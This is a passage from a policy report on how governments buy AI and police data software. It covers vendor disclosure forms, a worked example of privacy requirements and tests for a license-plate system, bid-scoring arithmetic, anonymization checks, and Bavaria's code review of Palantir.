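The study's sample covers city services in general, including chatbots for residents, permit review and the detection of urban blight. The study gives no separate results for police or court products. All nine vendor interviewees worked for companies with at most 200 employees. Axon, Motorola and Palantir are far larger and have more lawyers to prepare careful answers and more market power to refuse questions.

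Participation was voluntary, and the researchers recruited people who were already active in the coalition. Vendors that avoid such groups may well disclose less. But a vendor might tell a buyer more in a confidential meeting than it would put in a searchable registry, so a determined buyer might learn more than the scores indicate.

The rubric measures how much a vendor discloses, not whether the answer is true or the practice is acceptable. The study's example of a top-scoring answer on training data comes from the vendor of a writing assistant, which uses text from free personal accounts to train and improve the product after removing identifying details. The answer discloses this secondary use clearly, but many police forces would want to forbid it. A vendor that never trained on customers' text but described its training vaguely would score lower.

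The rubric was also not designed for scoring a form with many separate questions. Kuehnert and colleagues had to decide which answers counted toward which subject, choices that other researchers might have made differently. They treat the scores as a guide to patterns across the forms and do not use them to rank vendors.

### Why vendors hold back

The vendors' main worry was that anything they wrote to a government could become public. One said that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and that a competitor could get the answers. Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Legal risk also made vendors cautious, particularly small firms without compliance staff.

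Some vendors could not answer because many products send text to another company's language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the vendor may not know what data was used to train it or under what license. Several interviewees suggested replacing some of the open questions with a list of common models to choose from.

Vendors also treated the FactSheet as advertising, understandably, since the registry works as a catalog. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the company's product. Buyers sometimes encouraged this. A city finance specialist wanted to know whether an AI product solved the problem and did not care how it worked. Other agency staff wanted technical details, but both vendors and agency staff acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret them.

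These reasons help explain the poor answers about training data and testing, but they would be a weaker excuse for silence about privacy. A vendor can reveal that it deletes records after 30 days without losing a competitive advantage. A vendor that relies on another company's model can still name that company, list the data it receives and say how long it may keep them. For a court considering a tool that summarizes sealed files, those facts matter more than the contents of the original training data.

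### A way to start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet cannot serve as a product assessment, but can start a conversation between a vendor and an agency. They attribute the vague answers mostly to a conflict between what governments want to learn and what vendors can safely publish, and do not accuse vendors of bad faith. They advise the coalition not to base a planned quality certification on FactSheets alone, and want agencies to add stronger methods, such as independent audits and tests of the system itself.

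An agency can still use an incomplete answer to ask a better question. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could then ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it did not feel that the agency was trying to catch it out.

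This approach has weaknesses for police and court purchases. A good relationship with a vendor can turn into dependence, as the Met's long pilot with Palantir suggests. In a formal competition, evaluators have to treat bidders equally, so they cannot give a favored company repeated chances to improve its answers. Residents also have no access to what a vendor says in a private conversation, as they would to a form in a public registry. The agency should get the vendor's follow-up answers in writing and attach the important ones to the contract.

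The coalition's model agreement requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it current, but this does not by itself make every answer a binding promise. The buyer could add a clause in which the vendor guarantees that its answers are accurate and agrees that a false answer is a breach of contract. Vendors might then write less, so the questions would have to be specific enough to make a vague answer obvious.

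The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. That would probably produce more fact sheets, but it would not have improved the answers of the 18 vendors that discussed performance without giving figures, since they had already answered the question. Their answers might have been more informative if they had been required to give a figure, along with the test data and the date of the test.

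Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether more specific rules get better answers. One candidate for study is New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software, which requires auditors to calculate an "impact ratio" comparing how often the software favors different groups. Specific rules would suit privacy questions well, since many have short answers, such as a number of days or a list of agencies.

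### The earlier study of city purchasing

Three of the FactSheet study's authors, Nari Johnson, Ravit Dotan and Hoda Heidari, had earlier worked on the interviews with 19 city employees about how AI purchases bypass formal competition. The first version of that research, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, appeared in November 2024, and the final version, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues), appeared in 2025.

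The researchers conducted the interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, just as the coalition was starting. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part, representing all four regions of the United States. Most of the city employees they interviewed worked in technology or innovation departments. The employees described each step their city would take to buy an AI system and what they found difficult. The researchers defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the study includes older risk scores as well as chatbots. They also checked the interviews against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

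Cost thresholds mattered because they let employees acquire cheap or free AI without the checks that apply to other purchases. All seven cities already used AI from vendors, including to help law enforcement, and five could not build their own.

The employees also said they had too little leverage with AI vendors, which limited what they could ask for. A city that dislikes a vendor's answer and can't build an alternative has to find another vendor or go without. But leverage varies. Flock accepted every change Berkeley's city attorney proposed to a contract worth up to about $2 million, while a town buying a few subscriptions would probably have to accept the standard terms.

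The study's researchers found participants through personal contacts and introductions, which helped people speak openly but skewed the sample toward large cities. Small towns may have even less expertise and leverage. The study also left out vendors and residents, so it gives only the buyers' account of why negotiations fail.

The 2026 FactSheet study shows what vendors disclose and offers an early indication of what governments can achieve by asking together. The coalition gave cities a common set of questions and the combined bargaining power of hundreds of buyers, and vendors answered the questions for at least 39 products. But most of the answers lacked the details about training data and performance that a careful buyer would need. No published study seems to have tested whether agencies that use the form get better contracts, or counted how many AI purchases still go unreviewed.

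Together, the two studies show how police could give a vendor training data without the city's approval. The writing assistant in the FactSheet study trained on text from free personal accounts, and a city's purchasing checks are most likely to miss free products. If an officer used such an account to tidy up a witness statement, the vendor could train on it. Making FactSheets a condition of contracts would not prevent this, because the city signs no contract for a free account. A police force would need a rule that covers every AI tool its staff use for work, including free ones, and could block unapproved tools on its own devices.

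## Checking privacy requirements when comparing proposals: a worked example

Vendors' FactSheets often leave out the details a buyer needs, so evaluators have to check products themselves. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines how far experts can check AI systems against two public purchasing checklists. It starts from the premise that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection". The paper assumes that the buyer has all the experts it needs, but a police department with one technology officer has to rely on simpler checks.

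Suppose a US city wants a license-plate search system that runs on the vendor's servers. (The city, the vendors and the figures are invented.) Its call for proposals has five mandatory privacy requirements.

| Requirement | Evidence with the proposal | Test before award | Contract remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The vendor shall delete each plate record, including images, metadata and backups, within 30 days of capture, unless the city has marked it as evidence in a numbered case." | A diagram of every place that holds the data, with a deletion schedule for each | Set a test account to keep data for one day, load 20 invented records, mark two as evidence, and search for all 20 two days later | A fixed sum for each day of delay, and a right to end the contract after repeated delays |
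| "Only the agencies named in Schedule 1 may search the data or receive alerts from them. All other sharing shall be off at delivery." | A list of every sharing feature and its factory setting | Open a new account with factory settings, then try to search it as an unlisted agency | Notice within 24 hours, a fixed sum per incident, and a right to end the contract |
| "The vendor shall not use the data, or anything derived from them, for any purpose except serving the city." | The name of every company that receives the data, and the sources of the product's training data | Ask one of the vendor's engineers to open a test record without the city's permission | An audit at the vendor's expense, and withdrawal of any model trained on the data |
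| "The system shall log every search, export and change of settings, including those by vendor staff, with the user, time and stated reason. No user shall be able to alter the log." | A complete sample log, and a list of actions that the system does not log | Carry out a scripted list of actions, compare it with the log, then try to delete an entry | No fee for any month with an incomplete log |
| "Within 30 days of the contract's end, the vendor shall return the data in an open format, delete all copies, including its subcontractors' copies, and certify the deletion in writing." | A sample export and a blank deletion certificate | Close the test account, open the exported file, and ask the vendor to try to restore the account | The city keeps 10% of the last year's fee until it has the certificate and any audit it wants |

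The one-day setting lets evaluators test deletion without keeping the competition open for a month. The test shows that automatic deletion works and leaves evidence in place, but not that the vendor will choose the right setting for the city's real account, so staff should repeat the check after installation. They can't search the vendor's backups themselves, but they can ask the vendor to restore one from the test period while they watch.

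If evaluators run *n* random searches and all of them appear in the log, they can be 95% confident that the log misses no more than about 3/*n* of searches. That limit is about one in seven for 20 searches and 1% for 300. But gaps in a log are rarely random. A log might cover the website but not the phone app, or local officers but not outside agencies. A script that uses every route into the system is therefore a better test than hundreds of searches by the same route.

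No test before the award can prove that a vendor won't reuse the data later. The engineer's attempt to open a record shows only whether the system blocks unauthorized staff. The city can plant invented plates in its live data and watch for them elsewhere, which might expose a sale or a leak but would not reveal that the vendor had trained a model on the data. Encryption with keys that only the city holds protects the data better, though a system that searches plates on the vendor's servers usually has to decrypt them there. For this requirement, the city depends heavily on its right to audit.

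The city holds back money because a vendor may fail to delete data after the contract ends, when termination is no longer a remedy. Deleting the records would not undo any training on them. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide for English councils written with Britain's data protection and equality regulators, also raises this problem. To avoid the problems with Berkeley's proposed penalty, the fixed sums in the table should estimate the city's losses and should not be its only remedy.

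### What the purchasing guides offer

Three American guides cover most of these points, but at different stages of the purchase. ACLU of Illinois' *Smart Procurement* (2024) begins before the call for proposals. Officials first assess the technology's own risks, such as unwarranted surveillance, and should be willing to rethink the purchase if they cannot solve the problems they find. They then send vendors a questionnaire with the call, score the answers, and place the purchase in one of four risk levels from low to severe. *Best Practices for Government Procurement of Data-Driven Technologies* (Richardson, 2021), published with Rutgers Law School's information policy institute, provides questions for comparing proposals and says buyers can ask again for missing information during negotiations. The Council on Criminal Justice's guide mainly lists contract terms, with a core set for every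 system and extra ones for systems that pose a substantial risk.

| Subject | Council on Criminal Justice | ACLU of Illinois | Richardson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The contract must specify it | How long, why, and whether deletion is automatic | How often the vendor deletes data, and whether it keeps metadata |
| Secondary use | No model training without explicit written consent | Whether the vendor will sell or use data for any purpose outside the agreement | Whether the vendor will use data for other commercial purposes |
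| Audits | A right to audit data practices in every contract | Whether the vendor accepts independent review | Past audits, or else consider audit rights |
| Updates | Notice, new validation, and a right to refuse those that change the risk | How the vendor develops and delivers security updates | Whether the buyer can keep earlier versions |

The difference on audits matters most. Richardson suggests considering audit rights when a vendor has no past audit that it is willing to share. The Council on Criminal Justice's approach of always including the right is safer, because a good audit from last year doesn't show what the vendor will do with this city's plate data. On secondary use, Richardson's question would reveal a perpetual license to the data in a vendor's standard contract, but the ACLU of Illinois' question might not, because the vendor could truthfully answer that it will not use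 the data for any purpose outside the agreement.

The ACLU of Illinois questionnaire is the best of the three guides on details that police buyers tend to miss. It asks what the vendor does when it receives a subpoena, which data each outside company gets and why, and whether staff could trace, after a security breach, who had used the data. On audit logs, it asks only which requirements the vendor has documented. None of the three guides alone would give the city the log requirement in its call for proposals.

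The guides also leave most of the numbers and tests to the buyer, which makes sense because they cover everything from chatbots to drones. An official has to fill these in before copying anything into a call. The Local Government Association tells councils to make contract clauses "proportionate and quantifiable", which is a good check for anything borrowed from a guide.

### How much each kind of evidence proves

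The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The costs are rough estimates of what the buyer would spend. Some vendors will also add their own costs to the price.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | That the vendor accepts the requirement | That the product meets it | Almost nothing |
| Document, such as a manual or data diagram | How the vendor says the product works | Whether the description is accurate or current | A few hours |
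| Certificate | That an outsider checked certain controls at a certain time | Anything outside the certificate's scope | A few hours to read the scope |
| References and past audits | How the product behaved for other customers | How it will behave with this buyer's settings | A few days |
| Live demonstration with test data | That a function works in the version shown | What happens out of sight, or after an update | Several days of staff time |
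| Inspection of settings or code | What the system is set up or written to do | How people use it | Hours for settings; weeks or months of specialists' time for code |
| Independent audit | Whether the system and the people running it followed the rules over a period | What they will do next | An outside firm's fee, again for each audit |

Even a promise has some value, because the buyer can copy it into the contract and sue over it.

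Buyers can easily overrate certificates. A common one in the United States is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. It always covers security, but covers privacy only if the company chooses to include it. A "type 1" report describes the controls on one date, while a "type 2" report also tests whether they worked over several months. A buyer should ask for the full report rather than rely on the logo, and check that it covers the product being offered.

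For references, Richardson recommends talking to the vendor's other customers, including other agencies in the same jurisdiction. Vendors tend to suggest satisfied customers, but a buyer can find less satisfied ones by searching council minutes for canceled contracts. The buyer can then ask each customer when it last checked its own sharing settings, because one that has never checked can offer little evidence about data sharing.

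A vendor can easily game a demonstration by preparing an account with sharing turned off and logging turned on. The Local Government Association wants buyers to consider this risk with any test. The city should have its own staff use the keyboard, create the account during the session, and choose the plates on the day. It should then run the same script on the installed system before paying, and again after major updates.

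The demonstration should use invented records. Franziska Görlitz of the German civil liberties group GFF told heise online's *Police Data Analysis* that people "end up in police databases quite quickly", including witnesses and whistleblowers. Staff should not copy these people's records to three competing vendors for a sales test. Invented records can be too tidy to show how software handles misspelled names or misread license plates, so staff should add some errors.

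The order of the table also depends on the question. A short test with a new account is a better way to find out whether sharing is off by default than a long code review, because the code may allow both settings. But a demonstration is nearly useless for finding out whether the software has a hidden way of sending data to the vendor, so someone has to look inside the software.

### Bavaria's inspection of Palantir's code

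Bavaria's police had the software they chose inspected. On March 7, 2022, the state announced that its criminal police office had chosen Palantir to supply a case-analysis platform, known by its German initials as VeRA. In the announcement, Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2022), Interior Minister Joachim Herrmann promised that an independent German research institute would check the software and all its source code before the police introduced it. Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program.

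In June 2022 the police hired the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology. The interior ministry of neighboring Baden-Württemberg gave a detailed public account in its answers to opposition legislators led by Julia Goll (Goll (2025), in *Palantir Gotham*). Palantir gave the institute the complete source code of the current version and access to a development environment, a workspace for building and running the software. The reviewers examined code by hand, scanned it automatically for weaknesses, and ran penetration tests (simulated attacks). They also considered how the police would handle updates. They found no functions that would let data leave improperly or allow unauthorized access.

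This is much stronger evidence than most police buyers get. Bavarian authorities considered the procedure unprecedented because Palantir had to open its central trade secrets to outsiders. But the ministry in Baden-Württemberg was describing another state's review, partly from information it had received, and the institute's full report does not seem to be public. The public can't see which parts the reviewers tested most thoroughly or what minor problems they found.

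Politicians have also claimed more for the review than it can support. In 2025 Herrmann said it had proved that data protection was fully upheld (Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2025)). A paper of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's parliament, says the review showed that the software guarantees "maximum" data security and data protection. A search for back doors and security holes cannot show that, because software with flawless code can still keep a witness's records for too long or let an officer look up a former partner. Of the invented city's five requirements, the review would have helped most with unauthorized sharing and secret copying by the vendor, but it would have been little help in judging whether the police had chosen a lawful retention period.

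In a related argument about the state of Hesse's law on police data analysis, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, points out that configuration, training, updates and the vendor's decisions determine which data the software combines and what counts as a match. Two systems that the law permits could therefore work in fundamentally different ways. A code review does not settle those choices, so a buyer also needs to inspect the settings and record every change.

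It is also difficult to make sure that the police run the same code that was reviewed. In *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem*, two Green legislators, Adjei and Schulze (2022), asked Bavaria's interior ministry how it would do this. The ministry replied that the question was mainly for the reviewers, who would consider testing the installed software in a laboratory. One standard method is to build the program from the reviewed code and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the installed program. The fingerprints will differ if even one character has changed.

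They also asked whether an institute would repeat the full review after every update. The ministry answered that the contract let Bavaria recheck the code at regular intervals, and that further reviews would depend on the results of the first. Baden-Württemberg planned to use special tools to scan updates for back doors. Scanning is a reasonable compromise on cost, but it is less thorough than the original review.

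Bavaria added other safeguards to the review. The platform runs in the police's own data center, separated from their other systems. Palantir's staff must pass security checks and work on police premises with an escort, and the contract prohibits remote maintenance. The state can end the contract immediately if Palantir violates its "no-spy" clause. These safeguards would reduce the damage from any back door the reviewers had missed. A city that buys a vendor-hosted system gives up most of these protections, and the vendor can quickly replace the reviewed code.

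The code review came after the award, so a bad result would have forced Bavaria either to accept the problem or to get out of a five-year contract worth about €5 million a year. A buyer can keep more bargaining power by reviewing the leading bidder's code before signing, or by making the contract take effect only if the software passes the review.

### How the scoring can undo the requirements

Suppose two vendors answer the invented city's call for proposals, and both promise to meet all five requirements. For each requirement, the city gives no points for a promise alone, one point for convincing documents, and two points if a test confirms the promise. The city excludes any system that fails a test.

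Vendor A won't provide a test account, but it sends good documents on retention, sharing and logging, and gets 3 points out of 10. Vendor B passes four tests. No test can settle secondary use, so Vendor B gets one point there for its documents, bringing its total to 9.

Price is worth 35 points, the same share as in Britain's facial recognition framework, and other quality is worth 55. The lowest bid gets all 35 price points. Every other bid gets the lowest price divided by its own price, times 35. Vendor A bids $800,000 and Vendor B bids $1,000,000, so A gets 35 points and B gets 800,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 35 = 28.

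| | Price (35) | Privacy (10) | Other quality (55) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 35 | 3 | 44 | 82 |
| Vendor B | 28 | 9 | 44 | 81 |

Vendor A wins by one point because its seven-point lead on price exceeds Vendor B's six-point lead on privacy. The city would be buying the system it knows less about, since Vendor A has not demonstrated any of the privacy protections it promised.

One solution is to set a minimum privacy score in the call for proposals. If the minimum is 5 points, the city rejects A and B wins. Another is to change the weights. If privacy is worth 20 points and other quality 45, and each vendor earns the same share of the points as before, the result changes.

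| | Price (35) | Privacy (20) | Other quality (45) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 35 | 6 | 36 | 77 |
| Vendor B | 28 | 18 | 36 | 82 |

The city did not need to double the privacy weight, because a weight of 12 would have been enough. The vendors are equal on other quality, so B's lead on privacy is 60% of the privacy weight, and that lead has to exceed seven points.

Before publishing the call, staff can convert the weights into money to check whether they reflect what the city wants. Under the original weights, B would have tied with A at a price of about $965,500, so the city was willing to pay about $165,500 more for a system with 9 privacy points than for one with 3. Under the new weights, it would pay about $417,400 more. Councilmembers may well find these sums easier to judge than a weight of 10 or 20.

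A minimum score is the safer choice for anything the city considers essential, but a rejected bid can still decide the winner if its price is used to score the others. Suppose a third vendor, C, bids $1,250,000 and scores 9 on privacy and 50 on other quality. If the city excludes A but still uses A's $800,000 as the lowest price, C beats B by 81.4 to 81. If it uses B's price instead, B beats C by 88 to 87. The call should therefore state that the city will work out the lowest price only from proposals that pass every minimum.

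### Testing a claim that data are anonymized

The invented city bans all secondary use, so its vendor has no reason to anonymize anything. Many other buyers will have to consider anonymization, because vendors ask for a license to use anonymized data. The Council on Criminal Justice also wants vendors to use "k-anonymity, differential privacy, or equivalent" to anonymize any data that the contract allows them to share, but these methods offer very different protection.

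The crudest method is to replace each plate with a code. If the vendor makes the codes with a standard public formula, anyone can run every possible plate through the same formula and look for a match. There are about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, and a good graphics card can try them all in minutes. A secret key prevents outsiders from doing this, but a vendor that holds the key still can.

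Even perfect codes leave the pattern of journeys intact. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, examined fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people, with times rounded to the hour and places no more precise than the nearest phone mast. Four random points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half. By the formula the researchers fitted to their results, making the data ten times less precise would reduce the share of people who could be singled out by only about a fifth.

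An attacker who has singled out a record still has to know where the person was on a few occasions to name its owner. This is often easy to learn about drivers, since a neighbor knows when a car leaves home and a colleague knows when it reaches the office.

Later research found that large populations offer little protection. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset covering 60 million. The study closest to the city's problem is *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* (2019), in which Gao, Sun and Cai used plate-reader records from Guangzhou, China. Five sightings singled out about 90% of people, even with times rounded to half a day.

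A buyer can run the same kind of test on a vendor's claim, inside its own systems if it uses real records:

1. Ask the vendor to anonymize a month of plate records by its usual method, and keep the originals.
2. Pick 1,000 vehicles at random from the originals, and four random sightings of each.
3. For each vehicle, count how many of the anonymized histories contain all four sightings, after rounding times and places as the vendor does.
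4. Divide the number of vehicles with exactly one match by 1,000.

If the answer is 0.9, four sightings single out 90% of vehicles, and the data are not anonymous in any useful sense. A low figure is encouraging but doesn't prove the data are safe, because an attacker might know five sightings, or unusual ones such as a trip at 3 a.m. Staff should repeat the test with different numbers of sightings. If the vendor has split each vehicle's history into days and given the vehicle a new code for each day, staff should test whether regular commutes allow them to link the days again.

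K-anonymity means that each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others on the details an attacker might know. With *k* = 5, the attacker can narrow a driver down to no fewer than five histories. K-anonymity is hard to achieve for month-long journeys without removing most of the detail. It can also fail to protect people who share a secret. If all five vehicles visited the same addiction clinic, the attacker learns that the driver's vehicle went there without knowing which history is the driver's.

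Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a published result about any one vehicle, whatever else they know. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains a certain vehicle's records and the other does not. A method *M* of producing results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

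The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, including the vehicle can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly a limit. If a vendor advertises differential privacy without stating its ε, the buyer can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

In practice, the vendor adds random noise. Suppose it publishes weekly traffic counts for each camera and counts each vehicle at most once per camera and at no more than ten cameras. For ε = 1, a standard method adds noise that changes each count by ten vehicles on average. This hardly matters on a road with 20,000 vehicles a week but makes the count useless for a lane with 15. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. After a year of weekly counts, the values of ε for a vehicle that passes every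 week can add up to 52.

The buyer should ask for the total ε (the limit on privacy loss) over the whole contract, and whether the differential privacy guarantee protects a vehicle's entire history or only a single sighting. Staff can't confirm the guarantee by looking at a few results, so they need a specialist to check the method and the code. Differential privacy suits totals and some kinds of model training, not police searches, because a search is meant to find one vehicle. A vendor can use it to share traffic counts safely, but still needs a 30-day deletion rule for the underlying records.

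### When strict requirements leave few bidders

Each of these checks gives a vendor a reason not to bid. In one example from the Local Government Association guide, a council interviews four chatbot vendors and drops three because they cannot answer questions about equality law, training data or where the data will be stored. The guide presents this as a success, and it may be, but a council left with one vendor can no longer use competing bids, its best argument for a lower price.

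Bavaria also ended up with one acceptable bid. Bidders needed at least one customer among German security agencies with 100 or more users, average revenue of €5 million a year and an average of 50 employees. According to the ministry's answers to Adjei and Schulze, two other companies met those conditions, but only Palantir's offer remained. The ministry did not explain in those answers why the others were eliminated, so we can't tell from them whether privacy requirements played a part.

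Rules on vendor size and past customers favor large vendors more directly than a 30-day deletion limit does. A start-up cannot show three years of revenue, though it can delete records as fast as Palantir can. A buyer that worries about competition should first ask whether it needs those rules. It is sensible to require some evidence that a vendor is stable when police will depend on its system, but a clause guaranteeing the return of the data might address much of the risk.

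The objection is fairer when applied to certificates and audits, because their cost is largely fixed and so falls more heavily on small companies. The city can accept other proof, such as a successful test, in place of a particular certificate. It can also require an independent audit only from the winner, and pay for it. No test in the invented call requires more of a vendor than opening an account and providing an engineer for a day or two.

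Small agencies may still lack the skills to run some of these tests. Most of the tests need only a spreadsheet, some made-up plate numbers and time, but few police departments could measure re-identification or judge an encryption design. The ACLU of Illinois suggests seeking help elsewhere in the same government, such as from the technology office, the internal auditors or an inspector general. Auditors know how to compare a log with a list of actions, even if they have never worked with plate readers.

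Agencies can also share evaluations. Bavaria ran its competition on behalf of a national police technology program, so other German forces can buy the platform without running their own. Baden-Württemberg did so, relying on the Fraunhofer review. Sharing the review made sense because few state police forces could have persuaded Palantir to open its code for another review. But Baden-Württemberg signed its contract in March 2025, almost three years after Bavaria commissioned the review, and ordered the software with a restricted version of a second Palantir product, Foundry. A buyer in that position needs to know whether the review covered the version and combination of products it is getting.

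For license plate readers, a state agency or purchasing cooperative could test each major version once and publish the test script and results. Each city would then repeat only the checks that depend on its own account, such as who can search its data and how long the data is kept. These checks take an afternoon, and a shared evaluation cannot replace them because settings can differ between cities.
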